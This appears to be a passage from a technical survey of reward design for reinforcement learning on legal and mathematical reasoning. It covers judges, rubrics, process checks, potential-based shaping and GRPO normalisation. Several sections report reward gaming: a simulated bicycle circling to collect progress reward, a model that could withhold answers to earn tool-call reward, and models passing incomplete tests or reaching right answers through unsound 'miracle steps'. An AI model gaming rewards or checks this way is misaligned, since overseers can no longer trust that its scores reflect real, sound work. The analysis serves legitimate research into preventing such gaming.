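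However, CALLM also trained for longer than the version without the judge. The first stage, without the judge, lasted at most 2,000 steps, and CALLM then trained for another 5,000 with it. A fair test would have given the other version 5,000 more steps too. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 0.08 gain came from the judge.

The evidence on reasoning is also indirect. CALLM's own judge gave it 0.74 and GPT-4o 0.53, but only CALLM had been trained to score well with that judge. Five volunteers, none of them compliance professionals, preferred CALLM's responses to GPT-4o's in 200 of 270 votes. They didn't see responses from the version trained without the judge, so their votes can't isolate the judge's effect.

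One published error shows how hard the judge's task is. A statement says that the boards of three reporting entities approved it. CALLM answered yes, but the label was no. The judge scored the reasoning 0.5, partly because "boards" might not mean the principal governing body. But the rules accept approval by the governing body of each entity, so CALLM's answer looks defensible. A judge can misapply a rule even when it is given the right one, and such errors matter more when a model is trained on the judge's scores.

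Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, used a judge with less to go on. Their 7-billion-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions on Chinese law. It first learned from about 17,000 examples of reasoning, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1, and then trained with GRPO on 8,000 questions. The reward was

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{Acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{Fmt}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{Legal}}$$

where the accuracy and format terms are 0 or 1 and the legal validity term is 0, 1 or 2. A general-purpose model of the same size supplied the legal score after reading the reasoning. Its instructions covered syllogistic argument, analysis of every answer option, and accurate citation of articles by number and full title.

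Those instructions describe good legal writing in general, whereas CALLM's judge is given the rules that decide the case. Cai and colleagues don't mention giving their judge the text of the cited statutes. If the judge had to recall each article from training, it could easily have passed a confident citation of the wrong one. The score also depends on whether the reasoning agrees with the correct answer, so it partly repeats the accuracy term.

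Reinforcement learning with all three reward terms raised the model's average on three legal benchmarks from 48.0% to 50.4%. To isolate the legal term's effect, Cai and colleagues plotted accuracy during training with and without it. The model trained with the term learned faster and reached higher accuracy, but they give no final figures for the comparison. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate the step-by-step legal reasoning that the term was meant to improve.

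*FaithMed*, a medical paper, sets different criteria for different types of step. A reward for legal reasoning could do the same. The judge would compare findings of fact with the case file and statements of law with the statute, and a calculator could check the multiplication. Each comparison is narrower than an overall judgment of legal validity, so a lawyer could more easily identify which ones the judge gets wrong.

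### Programs that follow a decision path

Some guidelines are strict enough for a program to check each step. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, found such a case in medical research. Before reviewers combine the results of clinical trials, they assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the findings. To assess how a trial assigned patients to treatments, a reviewer answers up to four questions:

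1. Does the paper report how the researchers randomised patients? If not, the risk is moderate.
2. Was the method truly random? If not, the risk is high.
3. Could anyone have predicted the next assignment? If so, the risk is moderate.
4. Is an imbalance between the groups at the start of the trial likely? If so, the risk is high, and otherwise it is low.

The model must write the name of each step, its reasoning, and an answer from a fixed list. It then gives the overall risk. The reward is

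$$R(Y;x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[w_t^{\text{n}}\,s_t^{\text{n}}+w_t^{\text{l}}\,s_t^{\text{l}}\right]+r_{\text{label}}$$

where $s_t^{\text{n}}$ scores the name of step $t$, $s_t^{\text{l}}$ scores its answer, the $w$ terms are weights, and $r_{\text{label}}$ scores the overall risk. Suppose every weight is 0.5 and the overall risk is worth 1. For a low-risk trial, a response answers the first three questions correctly, wrongly finds an imbalance, and still concludes that the risk is low. It gets 3.5 for its steps and 1 for its conclusion, out of a possible 5. An outcome reward would give it full marks, even though its own answers lead to a high risk.

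The program needs a correct answer for every step, but the original data had only the overall risk for each trial. Pronesti and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, read each trial and its correct overall risk, then write step answers to justify that risk. Two master's students checked 20 of the more than 3,000 training examples and found 96.7% of the step answers correct, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

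The comparison during training is exact, but a language model produced the answers it uses. The method moves the judging to before training, which helps because people can inspect and correct the labels, and the model being trained can't influence them with persuasive wording.

A program could also work out some labels from the decision path. The overall risk can be low only if the paper reported a random, unpredictable method and no imbalance was likely, so a low risk determines all four answers. A high risk could come from a non-random method or from an imbalance, so somebody still has to read the trial to find out which.

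Pronesti and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO and several rewards. On their main test set, CochraneForest, the results were as follows, with F1 averaged over the risk levels:

| Reward | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.9% | 31.6 |
| Overall risk only | 81.5% | 70.2 |
| Overall risk and the sequence of steps | 83.1% | 71.8 |
| Overall risk, the sequence of steps and their answers | 87.9% | 76.7 |
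| Sequence of steps and their answers, without overall risk | 40.2% | 35.3 |
| Overall risk and step scores from a general-purpose judge | 78.2% | 56.1 |
| Overall risk and step scores from a medical process reward model | 76.8% | 53.4 |

Rewarding the right steps in the right order raised F1 by 1.6 points over the outcome reward, and checking the steps' answers raised it by another 4.9. This is the most direct evidence that a procedural reward should check the content of each step. However, the prompt already listed the required steps, so the model may have had little left to learn from a reward for including them.

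The 6.5-point gain on CochraneForest probably overstates what a designer should expect on new material, because that test set is closely related to the data that supplied most of the training examples. On two other test sets, F1 rose only from 58.0 to 58.5 and from 45.1 to 47.2.

Both learned scorers did worse than the outcome reward alone. The paper's text says they improved on outcome-only training, but its table shows F1 falling by at least 14 points. This seems to conflict with the success of SRaR's judge. The results may differ because SRaR's judge answered narrow questions from a rubric, while this general-purpose judge rated the correctness of each step. The tasks and models also differ, so only a direct comparison could settle whether that is the reason.

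Step rewards without the outcome reward barely helped, which is odd because correct answers to the questions determine the overall risk. The model either still answered many questions wrongly or failed to draw the conclusion that followed from its answers. In a practical system, a program could apply the decision path to the model's answers, so the model would never have to state the overall risk.

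Pronesti and colleagues also measured coherence, the share of responses whose conclusion follows from their own step answers. Coherence was 89.5% for their best model and 50.7% for Llama 3.1 405B without this training. They didn't report coherence for the model trained on the overall risk alone, so the step rewards' effect on it is unknown.

The figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 75.0% of responses were both coherent and correct. Even if every incoherent response had been correct, accuracy would have been only 85.5%, but the paper reports 87.9%. The measurements may come from different sets of responses, or one of them may be wrong.

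Despite its name, this verifiable process reward model adds all the step scores together instead of crediting each step separately, so a response with three good steps and one bad one can still reinforce the bad one. These checks could be combined with SRaR's way of assigning credit, which would work better here than in free-form mathematics because every response has the same named steps.

### Partial credit for order and for logic

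Many procedures have a fixed order but no fixed list of answers. Process mining, which businesses use to compare records of their work with the intended process, can score how well the steps follow that order. *TACReward* applies it to a model's reasoning by measuring conformance, or how closely the recorded steps match an expected sequence.

A common measure counts the removals and insertions needed to turn the response's sequence of steps into the required one. Suppose a traffic claim requires liability, insurance and calculation in that order, but a response covers liability, calculation and insurance. Removing insurance from the end and inserting it in the middle takes two changes. In the worst case, removing all three steps and inserting the three required ones would take six, so the score is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

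Conformance could detect when a model subtracts the insurer's payment too late, which LexPam's coverage can't. But conformance doesn't check whether the insurance step is correct, and a program or a judge must first identify which sentences belong to which step.

*DeonticBench*, a benchmark for reasoning about rules, gives a model's logic program partial credit for sharing predicates (named relations such as `insurer_pays(claim, amount)`) with a reference program. If the reference program for a traffic claim used four predicates and the model's used three of them, a simple overlap score would be 0.75. This rewards a model for finding the legally relevant concepts before it can combine them into a working program.

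If the score compares only names, it has the same weakness as a keyword search, because a model could define `insurer_pays` but always set the amount to zero. But a designer could also run the logic program on made-up claims in which the policy pays 0, 2,000 or 10,000 yuan. A program that skipped the insurance step would fail some of those tests even if it gave the right sum for the original claim.

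### A rule, a solution or a decision tree

None of these methods needs a person to label every step, but each needs something else in its place:

| Method | Replaces step labels with | Checks responses with | Main weakness for legal procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics drawn from solutions, as in SRaR | Reference solutions, or sampled solutions sorted by their answers | A judge | May leave out duties that don't change the answer |
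| Judges given a rule, as in CALLM | The text of the rule | A judge | The judge may misapply the rule |
| Programmed checks, as in risk-of-bias assessment | A decision tree and a correct answer at each branch | A program | Somebody or some model must supply the answers |

In law, a written rule is the easiest of the three to obtain because the legislature has already published it. It is also the only one that reliably includes duties that don't affect the sum. Its main drawback is the extra computation during training. With the judge running, CALLM's training steps took roughly four to five times as long and needed a third graphics card. A decision tree requires most of the work at the beginning, and its checks then take almost no computation.

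Traffic compensation cases would suit a mixture of grading methods. The model could fill in the loss, the insurer's payment, the liable party's share and the final sum as separate fields. A program could then check that the final sum equals the share multiplied by the loss remaining after the insurer's payment. This check needs no step labels, and it would reject any response that recorded a payment and then ignored it.

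The program would not catch a model that entered zero for the insurer's payment without looking at the policy. In the operating-loss claim, that response would satisfy the program and get the right sum. The reasons for the zero have to come from the policy and the facts of the accident, so a judge given the rule, or a lawyer, still has to check them.

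## How a procedural term changes what training aims at

Keyword programs, judges and decision trees all produce a score for following the procedure, which the designer must combine with the score for the final answer. Supporters of sparse rewards worry that any added term will make training optimise for something other than the task, while those who favour shaped rewards reply that a model that rarely gets the right answer learns almost nothing without such a term. Under a theorem from 1999, one class of added terms can't change which behaviour is best.

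### Bonuses that cancel out

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a well-known case in which a shaping term produced unintended behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a learner that had to ride a bicycle to a goal and earned extra reward for progress towards it. It rode in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

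The next year, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of shaping term avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough estimate of how good the state is. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chose. If $\gamma$ is 1, the rider gains potential on the way towards the goal and loses the same amount on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing.

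The same cancellation happens over a whole response of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The first, $\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the prompt and is the same for every response to it, but the last, $\Phi(s_T)$, can differ between responses. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) therefore includes a condition from later work by Grześ that the potential of every final state must be zero in tasks that end after a limited number of steps.

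The potential doesn't have to be accurate. A poor potential can slow learning, but it can't make the wrong behaviour optimal, even if the potential changes during training. Müller and Kudenko trained simulated robots with a potential learned from a small model's comparisons of images. They chose the small model because it needed few resources, although its labels were less reliable.

The theorem describes the optimal policy, though, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Two shaping terms with the same optimal policy can still produce different models after a few thousand updates.

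### Coverage as a guide or as a goal

Element coverage can serve as a potential. Let $\Phi$ be 0.1 times the share of the three traffic elements that the response has named so far, with $\gamma$ at 1, and let it fall to zero when the response ends. Two responses to the operating-loss claim would then earn these shaping rewards:

| Event | Names all three elements | Skips insurance |
|---|---|---|
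| Names liability | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| Names insurance | +0.033 | none |
| Names the calculation | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| Ends | −0.100 | −0.067 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

If both responses reach 3,692.92 yuan, each gets a total reward of 1. Standard GRPO, which gives each response a single score, would train exactly as it does without the procedural term.

An algorithm that credits individual steps could make some use of the shaping reward. The model would receive a small reward as soon as it named insurance, before it finished the calculation, and this might help it learn which openings lead to correct sums. But the shaping rewards from any point onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever the model writes next, so it gets the same total whether it writes the insurance sentence or skips it. In the long run, the model gains from writing the sentence only if doing so raises the chance of a correct sum,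 which it does not in this claim.

LexPam instead adds its coverage score once, at the end, and never subtracts it. Without the format term, the response that names insurance gets 1.1 and the other gets 1.067. The two tied under the outcome reward, but now only the first is optimal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, make the same point about one-off bonuses for reaching a milestone. Unlike the bicycle's progress reward, a one-off bonus can't accumulate, but it can still change which behaviour earns the most reward.

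The weight therefore sets how much accuracy a model can lose by covering an element and still gain reward. Each traffic element adds 0.033 to the reward, as much as 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Suppose a model gets the sum right 90% of the time when it skips insurance, for an expected reward of 0.967. If discussing insurance reduced its accuracy to 88%, the expected reward would rise to 0.98, and training would favour discussing it. If accuracy fell to 85%, the expected reward would drop to 0.95, and training would favour skipping it. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one with full coverage, but few models are certain to be correct, so even a small bonus can reduce accuracy.

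Whether that is a flaw depends on the task. In Bahrpeyma's account of reward shaping, researchers judge the trained learner on the task reward alone. This makes sense when compliance is only a means to the right answer, as with the 10,000-yuan cap in the pedestrian's claim. A potential can guide the model towards the cap, and the model then needs no further reward for compliance.

If a court must state a finding even when it doesn't affect the award, stating it is part of the task. A reward that omits the finding is wrong for the task, and preserving that reward's optimal policies would preserve the mistake. The designer should add the finding to the task reward, accept that the optimal policies will change, and measure both compliance and accuracy in the final evaluation.

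The decision also determines how accurate the procedural score has to be. A keyword program that counts a restated fact as an insurance analysis does limited harm as a potential, because the bonus cancels at the end. If the same program sets a final bonus, its mistakes become part of the goal. A designer could include a judge's or lawyer's assessment of the insurance step in the task reward and use the easily computed keyword count as a potential to guide learning.

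### Why a small weight can dominate

Under GRPO, a procedural term with a weight of 0.1 can have more influence relative to the reward for a correct answer than its weight suggests, because GRPO divides each response's score by the spread of scores in its group.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a traffic claim. All have the wrong sum and the right format, and their coverage is 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If coverage has weight $w$, its average contribution is $w/2$ and the standard deviation of the rewards is about $0.373w$. The response with full coverage then gets

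$$A = \frac{w - w/2}{0.373\,w} \approx 1.34$$

The weight cancels, so the four advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 for any positive weight, whether 0.1 or 0.001. Training on that group rewards only naming the elements.

In another group, one response has the right sum but names no elements, while the other three have wrong sums but name every element. With LexPam's weights of 0.1 for format and coverage, the correct response gets a reward of 1.1 and each wrong one gets 0.2. The advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as they would be without the coverage term. The update therefore makes the three responses that name every element less likely.

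The same omission can therefore lower a response's advantage by very different amounts depending on the group. For example, suppose four responses have coverage 1, 2/3, 1 and 2/3. If all four sums are wrong, the responses with full coverage get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so omitting insurance lowers the advantage by 2. If the first two sums are right and the others wrong, the same omission lowers it by only 0.067, thirty times less.

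How often each case arises depends on how hard the question is. If each response has the same independent chance of being right, the frequencies for groups of four are:

| Chance that a response is right | All four wrong | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 41% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 41% |

A real set of questions usually has more all-wrong groups than its average success rate suggests. If a model never solves half the questions and solves the rest 40% of the time, its average is 20%, but 56% of its groups will be all wrong.

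LexPam introduces its coverage term on questions that a larger model got wrong, where groups in which every sampled response is wrong are probably common. From those groups, the model can learn only to follow the format and name the elements. Cutting the coverage weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would make no difference when the responses already follow the format. Sampling more responses per question would make a difference, because at a 20% success rate only 3% of groups of 16 are all wrong.

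The same magnification occurs in groups where every response is correct, but there it is useful. The outcome reward provides no training signal on these questions, while the coverage term can still train the model at full strength to state the required findings, and every response it reinforces has the correct sum.

### Ways to combine the two scores

A designer can keep the procedural term active in all-right groups and switch it off in all-wrong ones by gating it on correctness. If $r_v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is coverage, the gated reward is

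$$r = r_v\,(1 + w\,c)$$

Multiplying the two scores, $r = r_v\,c$, is stricter, because a correct sum with none of the required elements then gets zero reward, the same as a wrong sum.

Another remedy is to normalise each reward separately. GDPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO, computes a group advantage for each reward and only then adds them together:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\operatorname{mean}\bigl(r^{(k)}\bigr)}{\operatorname{std}\bigl(r^{(k)}\bigr)}$$

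Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th reward of response $i$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The method then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts. A simpler change is to keep the plain sum of rewards and not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is $r_i$ minus the group's mean.

The table gives the advantage that a response gains by mentioning insurance, for the groups with coverage 1, 2/3, 1 and 2/3. The weight is 0.1 except under multiplication, which has no weight. The GDPO figures are before batch rescaling. For comparison, the last column gives the advantage that a response with full coverage gains by getting the sum right.

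| Method | All wrong | Half right, among right answers | All right | Right sum over wrong sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum with GRPO | 2 | 0.07 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Gating | 0 | 0.06 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0.77 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| No standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

Only the last two methods give the insurance mention the same value in every group. Without the standard deviation, that value is the 0.033 the designer chose. With separate normalisation, it depends on how much coverage varies, so a response is penalised more for an omission that only one response in four makes.

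Neither method removes the problem completely. If every answer in a batch is wrong, GDPO's batch rescaling enlarges the coverage signal again. Common optimisers such as Adam have a similar effect because they normalise each update by the recent size of the gradients. The weight has its intended effect only if enough groups contain both right and wrong answers.

A different drawback of gating is that the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, so the main benefit of shaping is lost. Wang, Tang and colleagues measured that benefit in small grid-world games. In one, a program that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal succeeded 2.3% of the time with no intermediate rewards and 97.6% of the time with bonuses that a language model wrote and revised. Bonuses given only when the program reached the goal could not have guided it to its first success.

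Those bonuses were not potential-based, and similar ones hurt performance in a simpler game that requires crossing a gap in a field of lava. Success fell from 64.4% without shaping to 38.2% with the language model's first attempt at shaping. Results varied widely between runs, but a bonus seems most useful when the model almost never succeeds without one, and riskier when it often does.

The most detailed test of gating comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They trained a reward model on 103,000 pairs of reasoning texts. A language model had judged which text in each pair was better organised, more concise and more valid in its steps. All the texts ended in correct answers, so the reward model learned to rank reasoning rather than to predict correctness. They combined its score $r_t$ with the answer check as

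$$r = r_v\,\bigl(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. With coverage in place of $\sigma(r_t)$, an $\alpha$ of 1 would give pure multiplication. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 would be equivalent under GRPO to gating with a weight of 0.25, because GRPO ignores the overall scale.

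This reward raised average accuracy for three models by 2.0 to 3.8 points in mathematics and 2.1 to 3.9 points on other reasoning benchmarks, compared with training on correctness alone. Substituting an existing process reward model in the same formula gave smaller gains. The main comparison has no ungated version, so it is stronger evidence about the quality of the score than about the effect of the gate.

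There is also little direct evidence on separate normalisation. In SRaR, the step-by-step rubric method, merging the outcome and rubric terms before normalising barely lowered accuracy. The difference could be larger in legal tasks, because a keyword score can rise even when the answer does not improve.

Staging is another way to avoid all-wrong groups. LexPam adds coverage on the hard questions, but on the arithmetic alone, it would be better to add it on questions that the model already answers well. Most of the responses that the term reinforces there would also have the right sum, and the outcome reward would have little left to improve. LexPam's experiments do not include such a run. The drawback is that the model might learn to state the required findings only in easy cases.

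For duties that don't affect the sum, gating combined with such staging seems the safest starting point. It never rewards a response that mentions the right words but gets the award wrong, and it still favours the more compliant of two correct responses. But it gives no credit for good procedure when a response ends in an arithmetic slip, so a designer with a reliable judge might prefer separate normalisation, which gives some.

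### Which new methods preserve the objective

Several methods from 2026 use potential differences to train language models, and some cite the 1999 theorem in support. Whether the theorem applies depends on whether the potential is a function of the state alone and whether its final value contributes to the total reward.

Zhang, Li and colleagues claim that their gated reward preserves the set of optimal policies. Their proof defines the potential of a partial response as the thinking reward if the final answer is correct and zero otherwise. But a partial response doesn't determine whether its final answer will be correct, so this is not a potential in the theorem's sense. The potential also isn't zero at the end. In their sum, the thinking reward of the finished response remains after the other terms cancel, and the model receives it as a bonus.

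A small example contradicts the claim. Two correct responses with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3 earn 0.98 and 0.86 under the gated reward, but both earn 1 under the answer check alone. A policy that always produced the second response would be optimal under the answer check but not under the gated reward.

For any question with a correct answer, the response with the highest gated reward is correct, so a model able to produce any response would lose no accuracy. A real model might still give up some accuracy for a higher quality score. A model that was always right with a quality score near 0 would get an average reward of about 0.8, while one that was right 90% of the time with a score near 1 would get about 0.9.

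This failure to preserve the objective is an advantage for a court, because a model can't learn from an exact potential to choose the more compliant of two correct responses.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, are more explicit about changing the objective. Their method splits a response into segments where the model is most uncertain about its next token. At each boundary, it makes the model answer almost immediately, several times, and uses the share of correct answers as the potential. The advantage of segment $k$ is

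$$A_k = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\bigl[\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\bigr]$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.3. Unlike an ordinary discount factor, $\gamma_k$ depends on the length of the segment, falling from 1 for very short segments to 0.9 for long ones. With $\gamma_k$ fixed at 1, the bracket would be the change in the chance of success, the same quantity that VinePPO uses as step credit. Lower values act as a tax on long segments, and the tax is highest when the model is already likely to succeed.

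Ai and colleagues accept that a changing discount alters the original optimum. They instead prove the weaker property that, if $\alpha$ is below 0.5, every correct response earns more total reward than every wrong one. LexPam's reward also has this property. But the property doesn't constrain how a reward ranks wrong answers against each other, and that ranking is GRPO's only training signal when every response in a group is wrong.

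In mathematics, the penalty works as intended. Compared with GRPO, SHAPE raised the average accuracy of three models by 2.6 to 3.8 points and shortened their responses by 23% to 32%. In the operating-loss claim, the penalty would discourage compliance. Suppose the chance of a correct sum is 75% both before and after the insurance analysis, and the segment's discount is 0.95. The shaping term is 0.3 × (0.95 × 0.75 − 0.75), or about −0.011. SHAPE therefore penalizes the model for writing the analysis, whereas credit inferred from final answers is usually zero for such a step.

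Comparing SHAPE with an earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), shows why the difference between neighbouring potentials matters. As Ai and colleagues present it, MRT gives each segment a bonus based on the final outcome minus the segment's starting potential. Consider two correct responses, one whose segments start at potentials of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another whose segments start at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. Before weighting, the bonuses total 1.5 for the steady response and 1.9 for the one whose potential fell and recovered. Undiscounted differences between neighbouring potentials would give both responses the same total. Ai and colleagues also tracked how often the potential dropped from one segment to the next. This rate spiked late in training under MRT but declined steadily under SHAPE. The result fits their suspicion that MRT rewards detours, though other kinds of instability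 could produce the same spikes.

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. The model gives a short answer before the code runs and another after it has used the result. Each answer scores +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is missing, and the reward for the tool call is the second score minus the first. *TACO* normalises this reward separately from the outcome reward and gives it a weight of 0.15. When a tool call turns a right answer into a wrong one, *TACO* switches this reward off and lets the outcome reward penalise the code and the reasoning after it.

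The difference resembles a change in potential, but it starts after the model's opening reasoning, so its total depends on how good that reasoning was. If two responses both end in the right answer, one that was already right before the tool call earns 0, and one that was wrong at that point earns 2. A model could therefore in theory get more reward by withholding an easy answer until after it has cropped the image. Starting the sum at the prompt would also credit the opening reasoning and give both responses the same total.

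Their experiments suggest that this isn't a serious problem in practice. Responses became shorter during training, and the final model answered faster than comparable ones, which would be surprising if it had learned to make needless tool calls. When the researchers rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%, and the accuracy reward during training ended below that of standard GRPO. A model can raise the sum, but not the difference, just by writing its answer early.

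TACO would still be a poor fit for a required step that doesn't change the answer. When the model already has the right answer before a tool call, TACO treats the call as redundant, which it usually is in image questions, and withholds outcome credit from the code and the reasoning that follows. If a designer treated the insurance analysis like a tool call, a model that already knew the correct sum would get no outcome credit for the analysis.

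## Whether correct answers come with sound reasoning

Supporters of outcome rewards expect training on correct answers to produce sound reasoning too. Researchers have tested this mostly in mathematics, by checking how often models reach correct answers through faulty steps.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable reward checks, treats a correct answer with unsound reasoning as a false positive (a response that earns a reward it doesn't deserve) only if the intended reward includes valid reasoning, as it would for a court.

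### What a reward for answers can teach

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. Their main assumption is that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. If these chances are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a share $p$ of responses reason correctly, the average advantages in a large group are

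$$\bar A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \bar A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 50 of 100 responses reason correctly and 45 of those get the right sum, while only 15 of the other 50 do. A right sum gets an advantage of +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22, so correct reasoning averages +0.61 and incorrect reasoning −0.61.

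But the 15 lucky responses also get +0.82, the same as the 45 sound ones. The theorem shows only that training favours sound reasoning over unsound reasoning in general, not that it does so among responses with the right answer.

The theorem also does not help with a step that leaves the answer unchanged, such as the insurance analysis in the operating-loss claim, because $\alpha$ then equals $\beta$ and both averages are zero. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, for example when a bias from pre-training happens to produce the right answer.

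Their experiments support the theorem in part. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome training, counting a solution only if its answer was correct and a smaller model judged its reasoning correct. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the trained model was more likely to produce at least one such solution, whether it had one attempt or 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on one with many physics problems. In the group's own training run, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose steadily, but a substantial fraction of the reasoning was still flawed on questions that the model almost always answered correctly.

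Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct responses from three models. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers alone, its accuracy improved, but the share of its correct responses with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

The two results may be compatible. Wen and colleagues calculated the share of flawed solutions among correct answers for each question and then averaged, while Ding and colleagues appear to have pooled all correct responses. As training enables the model to solve harder questions, its first correct answers to them may rest on flawed reasoning. These could keep the pooled share high even if reasoning improves on every question. Ding and colleagues did find that flawed solutions were most common on questions the model seldom solved. Still, neither study suggests that outcome training eliminates flawed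 solutions.

### Six ways to be right for the wrong reasons

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the faulty reasoning behind correct answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with an outcome reward and collected four responses to each of 170 mathematics problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, to propose categories. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then checked the responses and refined the categories.

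| Kind of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a rule on three numbers and declares it true for all | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after a confused derivation that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
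| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the relevant case | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The most common fault is also the closest to the skipped insurance step, because both rely on an unchecked condition that happens to hold.

### Answers that need no reasoning

Miracle steps suggest that the model got the answer from somewhere other than its derivation. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time.

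The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other faults. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some answers during pre-training and jumped to them when a derivation failed. They argue that easy problems or lucky guesses can't explain the results on their own, but acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation. The comparison may also be small. If it used the 21 cases in the table, the 20-point gap is about four cases. Having an answer among 64 candidates is also only weak evidence that the model knows it.

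A correct answer is more likely to be a guess when there are few possible answers. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes medical multiple-choice questions on which a model can reach the right letter through completely illogical reasoning. A sum like 3,692.92 yuan is hard to guess, but a model could have memorised it if the judgment was in its pre-training data.

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. They chose problems that the outcome-trained model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but its reasoning was faulty every time it did. Each leading model gave one response per problem, and human annotators found faulty reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The last figure may be too high, because o4-mini left out so many steps that annotators sometimes couldn't tell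 whether its method was valid. Larger models can therefore make the same mistakes, but these rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems because of how the 32 were chosen.

Mang and colleagues conclude that outcome training reinforces such shortcuts, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) suggests that rewarding bad solutions doesn't necessarily make them more common. In its experiments, models wrote computer programs and earned rewards for passing incomplete tests. About 9% of the rewarded responses failed stricter tests, and close to half of those were actually wrong. The paper attributes the undeserved rewards to "selection rather than learning", which suggests that training hadn't taught the models to exploit the tests.

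### The Rubric Reward Model

Mang and colleagues built a Rubric Reward Model in three stages to discourage faulty solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, covering the choice of strategy, the calculations and the logic connecting them. Each rubric had to accept any valid method and target the faults in the table, such as by requiring a solution to state why a denominator isn't zero. The researchers dropped problems that Gemini itself answered incorrectly.

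Gemini then used the rubrics to score a range of solutions from 0 to 10. Finally, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 1-\frac{|s_{\text{pred}}-s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

where $s_{\text{pred}}$ is its score and $s_{\text{target}}$ is Gemini's. A prediction of 7 when Gemini gave 9 would earn 0.8.

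The Rubric Reward Model detected faulty solutions better than an existing process reward model, with an F1 of 0.69 compared with 0.38. A model that received only the list of fault types, with no rubric for the problem, scored 0.55. Of the correct-answer solutions that the Rubric Reward Model gave full marks, 17.6% were still faulty.

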